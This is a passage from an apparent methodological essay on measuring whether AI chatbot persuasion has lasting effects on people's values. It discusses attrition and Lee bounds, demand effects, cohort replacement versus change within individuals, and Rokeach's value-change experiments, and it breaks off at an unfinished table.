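The more basic obstacle is that there is no past population in which researchers have observed both how people responded to a conversation with a language model and what they valued thirty years later. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so even its first users have only about four years of experience with it. Researchers could have such data by the 2050s, but it would describe people who began with the chatbots of the 2020s, and the link between short-term responses and later values might be different for the systems of the 2050s. The index also can't cover people who aren't born yet, because they have no short-term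 outcome to put into the formula.

### Old media as a substitute

Television, radio and newspapers have been around much longer than chatbots, so researchers could try to learn from them how short-term effects relate to long-term ones. This is reasonable because people probably judge and forget arguments from chatbots and newspapers in similar ways.

But studies of older media rarely cover long periods either. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read opinion pieces and found shifts of about half a point on a 7-point scale that persisted for at least a month, which counts as long-lasting in this field. Hill and colleagues looked back six weeks, and they note that most field studies of mass communication don't examine duration at all. To build a surrogate index for values, researchers would need records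 of people's immediate reactions to a broadcast or an article, and measurements of the same people's values decades later.

Older forms of persuasion also differ too much from one another to give a single formula for how fast effects fade. In *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt told people where the parties stood on an issue and found that about half of the influence remained after three days. After about six weeks, 5% to 10% of the effect of a presidential ad remained, compared with about a third for chatbots that argued for a presidential candidate. The ad and chatbot studies measured their effects differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a formula based on ads would underestimate how long a chatbot's influence lasts. A formula based on newspaper articles would give another answer, and the data don't show which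 medium AI resembles most.

The resemblance between chatbots and old media may also weaken with time. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot responds to each user, and its developers retrain it on what users write. Evidence from old media is most useful for the first weeks, where it supports the pattern of a steep drop followed by a slower one. It can't be used to estimate the level at which a chatbot's influence flattens out, which made the difference between a total of 6 points and one of 54 in the calculation above.

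## Who drops out, and who says what the researcher wants to hear

Ten months after their conversations, participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues still differed from the control group by 1.9 points. A difference that small could arise without any lasting change of mind. It could come from attrition, if the kinds of people who answered the follow-up differed between the two groups, or from a demand effect, if participants remembered what the AI had argued and gave the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

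### How dropout biases a comparison

How dropouts affect a study's results depends on when they leave. The second study in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested warnings about AI persuasion. In that study, 60 people quit during the opening questions, and another 135 quit after the researchers had assigned them to a group. The first 60 left before being assigned, so their leaving only narrows the range of people to whom the result applies. The loss of the other 135 could bias the comparison between groups, because the group they were in may have influenced their decision to quit.

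If a chatbot annoys the people who disagree with it most and they quit the experiment, the treatment group loses its most stubborn members while the control group keeps its own. The chatbot then looks more persuasive than it is.

Selective dropout can bias the result even when both groups lose the same share of people. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the conversation moves half of the treatment group by 10 points and the other half not at all, so the true average effect is 5 points. At the follow-up, 45 of the 50 people who changed their minds return, but only 25 of the 50 who didn't. In the control group, 70 people return for reasons unrelated to their views. Both groups return at a rate of 70%, yet the researchers would measure an effect of 450/70, or about 6.4 points.

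### Lee's bounds

In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009), the economist David Lee worked out how far unequal dropout could distort a result. Suppose 70 of 100 people return after the persuasive conversation and 60 of 100 return after the control conversation. Lee assumes that the treatment affects returning in only one direction (monotonicity), so here everyone who would return after the control conversation would also return after the persuasive one. The 70 then include about 60 people who would have returned either way and about 10 who returned only because of the persuasive conversation. The control group has no counterpart to those 10, so a fair comparison would leave them out.

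Nobody knows which 10 they are, but researchers can calculate the extreme cases. Removing the 10 highest ratings gives the smallest possible effect, and removing the 10 lowest gives the largest. Let the treated returners average 55 and the controls 50, an apparent effect of 5 points. If the top 10 treated ratings average 85 and the bottom 10 average 20, the bounds are:

lower bound: (70 × 55 − 10 × 85) / 60 − 50 = 0

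upper bound: (70 × 55 − 10 × 20) / 60 − 50 = 10.8

If return rates differ by 10 points between groups, an apparent effect of 5 points is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from zero to 10 points.

The bounds describe only people who would return after either conversation, and they depend on monotonicity. Persuasion can easily violate that assumption, since a forceful chatbot may bring back people it interested and drive away those it irritated. In the earlier example, 70 people returned in each group, so the method would trim nobody. Both bounds would equal 6.4, although the true average is 5.

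Researchers also use simpler corrections. One is to assume that the conversation didn't change the dropouts' beliefs and reuse their earlier ratings. When *Just the facts* did this for the 26 dropouts in its second experiment, the estimated effect of the AI dialogue on conspiracy beliefs was 12.5 points, compared with about 13 when they were left out. The assumption is cautious unless the conversation hardened the dropouts' original views. Another correction, reweighting, gives more weight to participants who returned and resemble the dropouts. If few young people come back, for instance, each one who does counts for more. But reweighting can adjust only for characteristics that the researchers measured.

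### Dropout in the AI experiments

Few people leave during the session itself. In Costello and colleagues' corrected data, only 50 (2.4%) of the 2,094 participants who passed the screening lack a complete pair of belief ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 3.5% to 5.0% of participants in each study after matching them with a partner. In their first two studies, people were less likely to drop out of conversations with an AI than with a human persuader, but the AI was still more persuasive under Lee bounds, which adjust for this difference in dropout.

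Some experiments had larger gaps in dropout between groups. In the experiment run after the first attempt on Donald Trump's life, 32 people dropped out of the group that discussed their conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Only three dropped out of the unrelated chat and none out of the group that read a fact sheet, though each of these groups was half the size. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that the range between Lee's bounds excluded zero for every significant result. After also allowing for sampling error, however, the researchers could no longer be sure that the chatbot had beaten the fact sheet.

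The persuasive conversation itself can cause people to drop out. In the first study of *Dialogues on Democracy*, 15.1% of participants dropped out of a live chat that tailored its arguments against election fraud claims to the information they had cited. The dropout rate was 6.9% when the chatbot just insisted that the claims were wrong, and 5.8% when the tailored arguments appeared in an ordinary survey form.

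That gap could explain most of the effect measured in the live chat, where tailored arguments lowered belief in fraud by 3.7 points more than plain insistence did. To correct for the gap, Lee's method would trim 8.8% of the people who had heard only plain insistence. If everyone trimmed had rated the fraud claim at 100, that group's average would fall from 67.9 to 64.8, removing 3.1 of the 3.7 points. The second study is less vulnerable because its dropout rates were similar, at 14.1% for the tailored chat and 14.9% for a chat about cats and dogs.

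Many more people drop out before later surveys. The table shows the share who came back after three conspiracy experiments. The first row comes from *Just the facts*, which reports new analyses of the original data, and the others come from *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold*.

| Experiment | Delay | Treated people who returned | Controls who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conspiracy study (Study 1) | 12 days | 78.0% | 78.7% |
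| After the first attempt on Trump | 2 months | 58.7% | 58.1% |
| After the killing of Charlie Kirk | 1 month | 85.7% | 81.6% |

The gap in the last row was not statistically significant (p = .095), but the researchers found a sign that different people had returned in the two groups. Right after the conversation, participants had answered a question about a cover-up. Treated people who later returned had given somewhat less conspiratorial answers than those who stayed away, while the reverse was true among controls. This kind of selection exaggerates a chatbot's lasting effect.

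At the follow-up, treated participants scored 3.3 points lower than controls on belief in other popular conspiracy theories, but dropout may have affected this result. Reweighting reduced the difference to 2.3 points, which was no longer significant. Lee's bounds ran from 1.1 to 5.7 points, but included zero after allowing for sampling error. Reweighting hardly changed the earlier result about the second attempt on Trump's life.

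Of the differences between people who drop out and people who stay, age may matter most for questions about generations. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 924 of 1,104 people returned after one week. Those who returned were 41 years old on average, and those who did not were 36. Reweighting barely changed the result, but a study that loses its youngest members fastest has less data on the people who will make up most of the population in thirty years.

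#### The ten-month follow-up

About 69% of participants in the three attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues (2,782 of 4,055) answered the survey months later. Return rates did not differ between participants who talked with an AI and those who talked with a human, and the AI's lead over the human persuaders remained after reweighting and bounding to account for dropout. However, the 1.9-point effect is measured against the control group, and an effect of that size is sensitive to small imbalances between groups.

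Suppose 70 of every 100 treated people and 68 of every 100 controls had returned, and the treated returners gave an average rating of 57. If the two extra treated people had both given a rating of 100, leaving them out would lower that average by 1.3 points, about two-thirds of the effect. The design makes such an imbalance less likely because participants had about four conversations each, on different issues, and the researchers randomly assigned a partner every time, so the same returner often contributed to more than one group.

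### Thirty years of dropout

If a panel keeps 97% of its members each year, about 40% remain after thirty years (0.97³⁰). If it keeps 90%, about 4% remain. A panel of 3,000 people would shrink to about 1,200 at the first rate and 127 at the second. With 127 people, the margin of error would be almost five times as wide as at the start.

Differences in dropout too small to notice in a single year also add up. Suppose 97% of controls and 96.5% of treated people stay each year. After thirty years, 40% of the controls and 34% of the treated people would be left. Lee's method would then trim about 14% of the remaining controls, the same share as in the example where the bounds ran from 0 to 10.8. Counting dropouts as unchanged would no longer help either, because with 4% of people left, it would turn a lasting effect of 5 points into 0.2.

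Some panels reach these retention rates. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics has followed American families since 1968. In *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1998) found that the panel had lost about half of its original members by 1989, which means it kept about 97% a year. Poorer people and people with unstable earnings or marriages were more likely to leave. Even so, they found no strong evidence that the losses had made the panel seriously less representative of the population.

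The Dunedin Study in New Zealand has kept a far larger share of its participants. It follows 1,037 people born in 1972 and 1973, and 938 of the 997 who were still alive took part at age 45. This shows that a study can keep nearly everyone for decades with enough money and personal contact. People who joined a survey platform for about £12 an hour have much less reason to stay.

A panel can also match the population on income and still misrepresent its values. Someone who answers questionnaires for thirty years may be unusually dutiful or trusting of institutions, and these traits are close to what a study of values would try to measure.

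### How repeated surveys change people

The people who stay in a panel may change because researchers keep questioning them, an effect called panel conditioning. A woman who rates freedom and security every year may think about them more than her neighbors do, or remember her last answer and try to match it.

Surveys can also change what people do. *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane and colleagues, 2011) describes five field studies that randomly chose which people to survey and then tracked what everyone did. In the three health studies, being surveyed made people more likely to treat their drinking water or buy medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, it had no detectable effect on borrowing. Frequent questions about diarrhea also biased estimates of the benefits of cleaner water.

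Both groups in a persuasion experiment answer the same surveys, so the surveys don't bias the comparison unless the questions affect the groups differently. A yearly question about a policy might remind treated participants of the AI's arguments and prolong an effect that would otherwise have faded. Researchers could check for this by giving a random part of each group no follow-up surveys until the final one.

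### Participants who want to help

Participants may also change their answers to please the researchers. The psychologist Martin Orne made this problem famous in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favor, they tended to ask why, whereas people who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked where.

Orne concluded that people in experiments want to be useful. They look for signs of what the researcher expects and may then behave accordingly. He called these signs demand characteristics.

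A persuasion experiment gives participants many signs of what the researchers hope to see. Someone who rates the same statement before and after a partner argues against it can easily guess the desired answer, while someone in the control group who discusses cats and dogs has no similar hint. Because the pressure to give that answer falls mainly on the treatment group, subtracting the control group's change doesn't remove its effect.

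### Experiments that create demand on purpose

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) tested how much such hints matter. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 online participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently move the results in that direction.

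De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, tried to push about 19,000 participants' answers up or down in 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with another person. The researchers told some participants that they expected high responses and others that they expected low ones. On average, the two groups' responses differed by 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers instead said that a high or low response would do them a favor, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations.

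The immediate effects in the original conspiracy experiments were larger than either figure, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, so a hint about the hypothesis could account for only a small part of them. Such cues could account for a larger share of weaker effects. Kalla's openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, less than the effect of an outright request for a favor. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the 1.9 points that remained after ten months amount to 0.08 standard deviations, less than the gap between the two hints.

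#### Why these results may not apply to persuasion

Mummolo and Peterson concluded that participants in survey experiments had a limited ability to adjust their behavior to the researchers' expectations. Critics of AI persuasion research can object that these experiments differ from a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. In a typical survey experiment, each participant reads one version of a short text and never sees the other, so even if she learns the hypothesis, she may not know how to support it. After a persuasive chat, she can easily do so by moving the slider towards the position the AI has just defended.

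She may also feel that repeating her first rating would seem rude or stubborn after the AI has responded politely to her reasons. But people who dislike being pushed may hide a real change of mind when the attempt to persuade them is obvious. It isn't clear which tendency is stronger, so researchers need to test for demand effects within AI conversations.

### Tests within AI conversations

*Just the facts* comes closest to such a test. In one version, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If people were mainly trying to please the researchers, this should have increased the effect. Belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, and the difference was well within the margin of error. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points. The announcement may also have made some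 people more compliant and others more resistant, leaving the average unchanged.

Stronger evidence comes from another version, in which the AI told participants that their theory was false but was instructed to use no facts or reasoned arguments. Participants could guess the researchers' aim just as easily, yet belief fell by only 3.8 points. If the wish to please the researchers was equally strong in both versions, it explains at most about a third of the standard effect.

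A similar calculation is possible using the human persuaders. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and both argued for a side. Ordinary survey workers shifted attitudes by 4.7 points, and the AI shifted them by 8.2 points more. If participants had changed their answers only because someone argued with them, the two should have had similar effects. Even if the survey workers persuaded nobody and their whole effect came from the wish to please, that wish would again account for at most about a third of the AI's effect.

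Both calculations could still underestimate demand effects. A better argument may give a polite participant a better excuse to change her answer without changing her private view, so compliance would increase with the quality of the argument.

#### Another reading of the field experiment

Demand effects are a third possible explanation for Kalla's result, along with rare exposure and weak arguments. Participants had little reason to suspect that the covert chatbot was meant to change their views, but the purpose of the overt conversation was plain. Some of the tenfold difference between the two effects could therefore be compliance. If compliance accounted for as much as a third of the overt effect, removing it would reduce that effect from 0.36 to 0.24 standard deviations, still seven times the covert one.

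### Defenses against the charge of compliance

Researchers often cite lasting effects as evidence that participants weren't just saying what the researchers wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were doing so would be unlikely to keep it up for months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold* similarly calls it implausible that participants would remember the expected answer one or two months later.

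This is a good argument, but only for the part of an effect that lasts. In the ten-month follow-up, 86% of the AI's effect had gone, perhaps because participants forgot the arguments, because they had first answered to please the researchers, or both. The argument is stronger for the conspiracy study, where almost all of the effect remained after two months. But participants answered the same question for the same researchers, so some may have repeated their earlier answer to be consistent.

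Effects on other beliefs are harder to fake, but only if participants can't guess which effects the researchers expect. Participants who have just heard a chatbot argue against one conspiracy theory can easily infer that they are supposed to doubt others too. Effects that appear in some cases but not others are more convincing. After the attempt on Trump's life, the chatbot lowered belief in a conspiracy but did not detectably raise trust in the official explanation, when investigators had hardly offered one. After Kirk's killing, when there was an official explanation, the chatbot raised trust in it compared with the unrelated chat. Participants trying to please the researchers would probably have reported more trust both times.

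When a study measures real donations, participants who want to please the researchers have to give up money to do it. In the donation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, participants could give up at most £1, the money came from the researchers, and participants knew the researchers would see their choice. The comparison with professional canvassers is more informative. The canvassers asked for the same thing but raised donations by less than 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for the AI. Participants could see what was wanted in both cases, so knowing this can't by itself explain the difference of almost 15 pence.

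The best protection is a follow-up that participants don't connect with the experiment. Researchers could place the question in a long survey run by another organization, or ask about a topic the chatbot never mentioned. The survey after the second attempt on Trump's life partly did this, since it concerned a new event and was also open to people who hadn't taken part earlier, and it found a clear difference. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment asked about an unrelated church shooting and found no effect on beliefs about it (a difference of 0.5 points, p = .75). These mixed results may mean that persuasion on one topic has little effect on beliefs about others, or that some of the original effect was compliance.

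### The conflict over thirty years

Demand effects should weaken over time as people forget what the researchers were looking for, and careful design can remove much of what remains. Attrition gets worse every year. Researchers can slow it with money and effort, but they can't prevent participants from dying or force those who leave to keep responding.

The remedies for these two problems also conflict. Panels such as the Dunedin Study keep their members partly by building a relationship with them over decades. Members who feel loyal to a study are the kind of participants Orne worried about, but if a disguised survey comes from an unfamiliar organization, that loyalty no longer helps keep them answering. As a compromise, the panel's own staff could ask about values among many other subjects, without singling out AI. Researchers would still have to compare people who spent their lives with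 different AI systems, and those systems may affect who keeps answering.

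## Whether adults change their values or new generations replace them

The persuasion experiments described so far recruited adults. If adults keep revising their values throughout life, these experiments at least study the right people. But if most people settle their values when they are young, and societies change mainly because younger people replace older people who die, even a perfect experiment on adults would miss most of the change in a society's values.

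### From Mannheim to Inglehart

In a 1928 essay, the sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the classic account of how generations form. He argued that people who live through the same events in their youth come to share an outlook, and that they interpret later events in light of those early impressions. A war or a depression therefore means something different to a 19-year-old than to a 50-year-old who reads the same newspapers.

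Mannheim used the term "generation units" for groups within a generation that respond to the same events in different ways. *Discourse of Generations* applies this idea to same-sex marriage and finds that attitudes are changing unevenly, because a cohort's influence on a person depends on her social position within it. Chatbots could also have uneven effects within a cohort. Teenagers who confide in one might be affected very differently from those who use one to check their algebra.

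Ryder brought Mannheim's idea into demography by describing the constant turnover of a society's members. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart then used it to predict how values would change. He argued that people most value whatever was scarce when they were growing up, and largely keep those priorities. Europeans who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War should therefore care more about self-expression, and less about economic security, than their parents did. On this account, values lag decades behind the conditions that produced them, because a cohort has little influence on the average until it makes up a large part of the adult population.

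### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

Suppose a population has three cohorts of equal size. In the oldest cohort, 30% support a norm, compared with 50% in the middle one and 70% in the youngest, so average support is 50%. The oldest cohort then dies, and a new one of the same size arrives in which 80% support the norm. The average is now (50 + 70 + 80) / 3, or 66.7%. Support has risen by almost 17 points without anyone changing their mind.

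If later cohorts also start at 80%, the average keeps rising until everyone with the old distribution of views has died. The last column of the table adds an invented effect of AI, which raises support by 6 points in each new cohort but doesn't change the views of anyone who is already an adult.

| Support in the three cohorts without AI | Average without AI | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 70 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
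| 50, 70, 80 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| 70, 80, 80 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | 86.0 |

A persuasion experiment on the adults in the first row would correctly show that AI had no effect on them. The population would still end up 6 points higher than without AI. If each cohort spans 20 years, the full difference takes 60 years to appear.

Real opinions sometimes change much as they do in this example. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries in 1972. Support for a ban was 55% among people born before 1928 but 25% among those aged 26 or younger. By 2019, only a quarter of Americans supported a ban, yet opinion within each of the original birth cohorts had hardly changed.

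Conversely, many individuals can change their values while the population's average stays the same. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports new research that found people's values shift in predictable ways as they get older. If every cohort goes through the same changes at the same ages, and the mix of ages stays constant, these shifts do not change the average. Evidence that adults' values change is therefore not enough to show that adults are the source of change in a society's values.

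### Separating replacement from change within cohorts

Suppose the two surviving cohorts in the example also become more supportive, rising from 50% to 55% and from 70% to 75%. The new average is (55 + 75 + 80) / 3 = 70%, a total increase of 20 points. Replacing a cohort at 30% with one at 80% contributes 50/3, or 16.7 points. The two increases of 5 points contribute 10/3, or 3.3 points. Splitting a total this way is called a decomposition.

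Real surveys cover dozens of birth years, so researchers often use a method that Glen Firebaugh published in 1989. They fit a line to everyone's answers:

support = *a* + *b* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Here *b* estimates how much support changes each year among people born at the same time, and *c* estimates how much it differs between people born a year apart. The two contributions are then:

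change within cohorts = *b* × years between the first and last survey

cohort replacement = *c* × change in the average birth year

The method can't isolate the effects of aging, because a person's age is the survey year minus her birth year. Any effect of growing older on people's views is included in one or both of the other terms. "Change within cohorts" also describes groups, so it can include the effects of immigration or of some members dying earlier than others. To find out whether individuals have changed, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly.

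### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts of what happens when someone answers the same question every few years. Under active updating, she starts from her last answer and adds whatever has influenced her since:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

Under settled dispositions, she has a fixed tendency that she acquired earlier in life, and recent events move her away from it only for a while:

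answer now = fixed tendency + temporary influences

Both accounts allow her answers to vary a lot. They differ in whether a change lasts, and three interviews are enough to test this. Suppose she gives one answer in the first interview and a different one in the second. If she has updated her view, her third answer should resemble the second. If she has a settled disposition, the first and second answers are equally good guides to the third. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated:

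expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The important number is φ, which equals 0.5 if both earlier answers predict the third equally well and rises towards 1 if only the second matters. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and α is a constant.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using three panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. Members of each panel gave three interviews over four years. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257 people, or 129, would have repeated their second answer in the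 third interview. In fact, 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.

This question was not unusual, and its φ of 0.62 was higher than for more than three-quarters of the questions. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for about 40% of questions. Most questions showed lasting change in less than 1% of the sample, and no question showed it in more than 5%. Views on gender, race, family and civil liberties were among the most settled. Changes in public behavior, such as going to church or joining a party, were more likely to last, perhaps because other people help keep them going.

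The settled-dispositions account predicts that a persuasion effect will fade to nothing, because a conversation is a temporary influence and people return to their earlier views. Hackenburg and colleagues detected an effect of 1.9 points after ten months. If that effect were permanent, it would be a small amount of updating.

#### What the panels could miss

Kiley and Vaisey point out that their constant α absorbs any shift that moves everyone in the same direction. If chatbots raised every adult's score by 2 points, φ would stay the same. A slant that all users receive could have this effect, so the test is better at detecting changes that differ from person to person. The survey's yearly averages would show a common shift, but not its cause.

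Measurement errors also push φ towards 0.5, because they look like temporary changes of mind. Even a low rate of lasting change can add up. If a different 1% of people changed their minds for good every two years, about 15% would have done so after thirty years. This would affect the average much more if most of them moved in the same direction than if they moved in opposite ones.

### Later tests

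*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), a follow-up, analyzed the same questions with a different statistical method that used all three answers instead of only predicting the last. Counting each question in each panel separately gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every panel for only three questions, all about behavior: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and keeping a gun at home. The result therefore doesn't depend on one statistical model, but both analyses come from the same researchers and the same data.

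Four years is a short time to look for lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels from five countries and 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits. He found strong support for persistent change within people over their lives, but the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

The two conclusions differ less than they seem to. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers had asked whether people change when they should have asked how much. Across 609 questions from seven surveys, individual change was common but generally small. It was less common among American college graduates than among people without a degree.

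If adults do change, one would expect major life events to be responsible. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) examined six of them: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. The study used surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare how people's political views changed after such an event with how other people's views changed over the same period. None of the six had a substantive effect on political views.

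A chatbot might shift adults' average values even if divorce and job loss don't. Two people who lose their jobs can draw opposite lessons about welfare, and their changes then cancel out in the average, but a chatbot can give both of them the same interpretation. These findings make large effects on adults less likely but don't rule them out, particularly as nearly all of the data predate chatbots.

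### The impressionable years

The cohort account depends on young people being more open to change than older people. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) tested two versions of this idea. The impressionable years hypothesis is that people are highly susceptible to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and that their susceptibility then drops sharply and stays low. Under the increasing persistence hypothesis, people gradually become more resistant throughout their lives.

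Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys conducted between 1956 and 1980 that had interviewed the same people several times. They corrected for unreliable answers, since a group that answers carelessly looks changeable even if its views are stable. The results supported the impressionable years hypothesis and contradicted the increasing persistence hypothesis. Some later research, however, found that people become easier to persuade again in old age.

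Young adults might change more simply because more happens to them. They leave home, meet new people and vote for the first time. *Opening "Openness to Change"* addresses this by looking at the Watergate scandal, which reached young and old alike. The paper's results support the view that young people give new information more weight. Chatbots also arrived for all ages at about the same time. If the young respond more strongly to the same exposure, an average over adults of all ages will understate the effect on the youngest cohorts, who will be around longest.

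Kiley and Vaisey's results fit this pattern only in part. Of the 108 questions that showed any updating, 22 showed a fairly consistent difference between age groups. On most of these, younger people updated more, and on some, such as whether most people can be trusted, all signs of updating disappeared after age 30. But on eight questions older people updated more. One was whether aging parents should live with their children, which people may not think seriously about until their own parents are old.

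*How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) gives 18 to 25 as the impressionable period. Persuasion experiments do include people of this age. Teng and colleagues, for instance, recruited young adults. Researchers could therefore use existing data to compare the effects on younger and older adults, though most samples contain too few young adults to measure a modest difference precisely. The experiments leave out people under 18, and Kiley and Vaisey suspect that most people settle their views on gender, family and race before that age. Their survey didn't interview anyone under 18, so they infer this from how little those views change afterwards.

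### The exception of same-sex marriage

American opinion on same-sex marriage is the strongest evidence that adults can change their values on a large scale. Support rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared this with hundreds of other attitudes in two major American surveys and found that none had changed more, or more quickly. Views on abortion are more typical. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who couldn't afford more children should have access to legal abortion, and 43.9% thought so in 2016.

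Cohort replacement is too slow to explain such a rapid rise. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied Firebaugh's method to a closely related question that the General Social Survey has asked for longer. The share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 27.2 points of the rise to change within cohorts and 17.4 to replacement. (The two don't add up exactly to the total, because the method fits straight lines to a trend that bends.)

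The balance between the two also shifted over time, as the table of percentage-point contributions shows.

| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The replacement of older generations by younger ones consistently increased acceptance, by between a quarter and half a point a year. Change within cohorts at first cancelled out this increase, then reversed direction and raised acceptance by more than replacement did. A projection based on how adults were changing in the 1980s would have been wrong even about the direction of their later change.

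Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, followed the same 1,378 Americans from 2008 to 2016. Between one interview and the next, 16% to 29% of them changed their position, mostly towards greater support. Some of these changes were surely temporary, as the abortion example suggests. But Kiley and Vaisey, who looked for lasting change, found signs of it on all six of their questions about gay rights. Lee and Mutz also found that age did not predict who became more supportive, so the change was not mainly among impressionable young adults.

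Lee and Mutz tracked the same people over time and linked growing support to getting to know gay people, becoming less religious and gaining more education. Rosenfeld also emphasizes personal contact, along with Bill Clinton's support for gay rights in his 1992 campaign. All of these are changes in people's surroundings that continued for years. The example shows that adults can change their views a lot when many influences push them in the same direction. People who worry about AI's influence expect constant chatbot use to have a similar effect. The example gives little reason to think a single conversation would be enough.

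Even this change may not have been a change in values. Kranjac and Wagmiller describe how public debate moved from religion and morality towards civil rights. Someone who had always valued equality could go from opposing same-sex marriage to supporting it without changing her values, because she now saw it as a question of equality. By contrast, Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of the recent change in opinion on marijuana to cohort replacement, although support for legalization also grew considerably.

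### Rokeach's attempts to change values directly

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change values themselves in a series of experiments that began at Michigan State University in the 1960s. Students ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and a comfortable life, in order of importance. Rokeach then showed some of them how earlier students had ranked the same list, with freedom first and equality much lower. He suggested that the earlier students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's, and invited the participants to compare those rankings with their own. A control group ranked the values without seeing the earlier students' rankings.

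Rokeach called the method self-confrontation. He thought that people who notice a contradiction between their values and their self-image become dissatisfied and change their values to remove it. He reported that students who had seen the comparison ranked equality higher afterward, and that the difference was still there more than a year later.

He also looked for effects on behavior. Months after the session, the students received a letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organization, inviting them to join for a small fee. Nothing in the letter connected it with the experiment. Students who had seen the comparison were more likely to respond than those who had not.

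#### The Great American Values Test

Rokeach later took the method out of the classroom by producing a half-hour television program with Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Joel Grube. In 1979, the main commercial stations in one part of Washington State all showed it at the same time, while a nearby city did not receive it. The program showed viewers how Americans ranked various values and encouraged them to think about their own views on equality and the environment.

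Two to three months later, people in both places received letters asking for donations to causes related to those values. *The Great American Values Test* (1984) reported that people who had watched the whole program without interruption changed their rankings and gave more money than people who had not seen it. If so, half an hour of television changed how much people donated months later, which is more than any AI experiment has shown.

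#### Criticisms

The classroom experiments were open to demand effects, because a student who has just heard that people like her care only about their own freedom can easily guess that she should rank equality higher. The NAACP letter is a good answer to this objection. But giving money for civil rights doesn't prove that a student's values have changed. She may have believed in equality all along and only needed a reminder to act on it, and Rokeach's explanation assumes that she already wanted to think of herself as fair.

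A ranking is also an imprecise measure, because one value can rise only if another falls. Equality could move up a student's list because she cares more about it or because she cares less about a comfortable life.

The television study has a more serious weakness because the researchers controlled which area received the program but not who watched it. People who watched the half-hour program on equality and the environment without interruption were probably more interested in those causes to begin with. The study also compared only one area that received the program with one that didn't, so local differences in income or politics could have affected donations.

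### Tests of a changed value

A value guides many opinions over a long time, so a real change in a person's values should have consequences that a changed answer on a questionnaire might not.

A change in values should last, so researchers should measure it at least twice after the intervention. Kiley and Vaisey found that about four in ten people who changed their answer on abortion had dropped the new answer two years later. A stable answer isn't enough to show that values changed, because people can also remember an answer and repeat it.

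Someone who has come to care more about equality should also answer differently on questions about pay, schools and courts that nobody discussed with her. *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen's doctoral thesis in the Michigan State series, was designed to test whether changing a value also changes attitudes towards things that serve it. More recently, *The Impact of Values on Issue Stances* (Vishwanath, 2025) used six American panel surveys and found that values drive changes in the same voters' policy views. If an experiment raises a value score but policy views never change, the score probably measured something else.

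A test of value change should measure whether people act on the value even when doing so means losing money, time or their friends' approval. The request to act should come from someone with no visible link to the study, as it did in Rokeach's.

The 2026 experiments on moral judgment and values meet few of these conditions.

| Experiment | Stability | New questions | Costly behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
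| Teng and colleagues | Two weeks, on the same scenarios | Not tested | Not tested |
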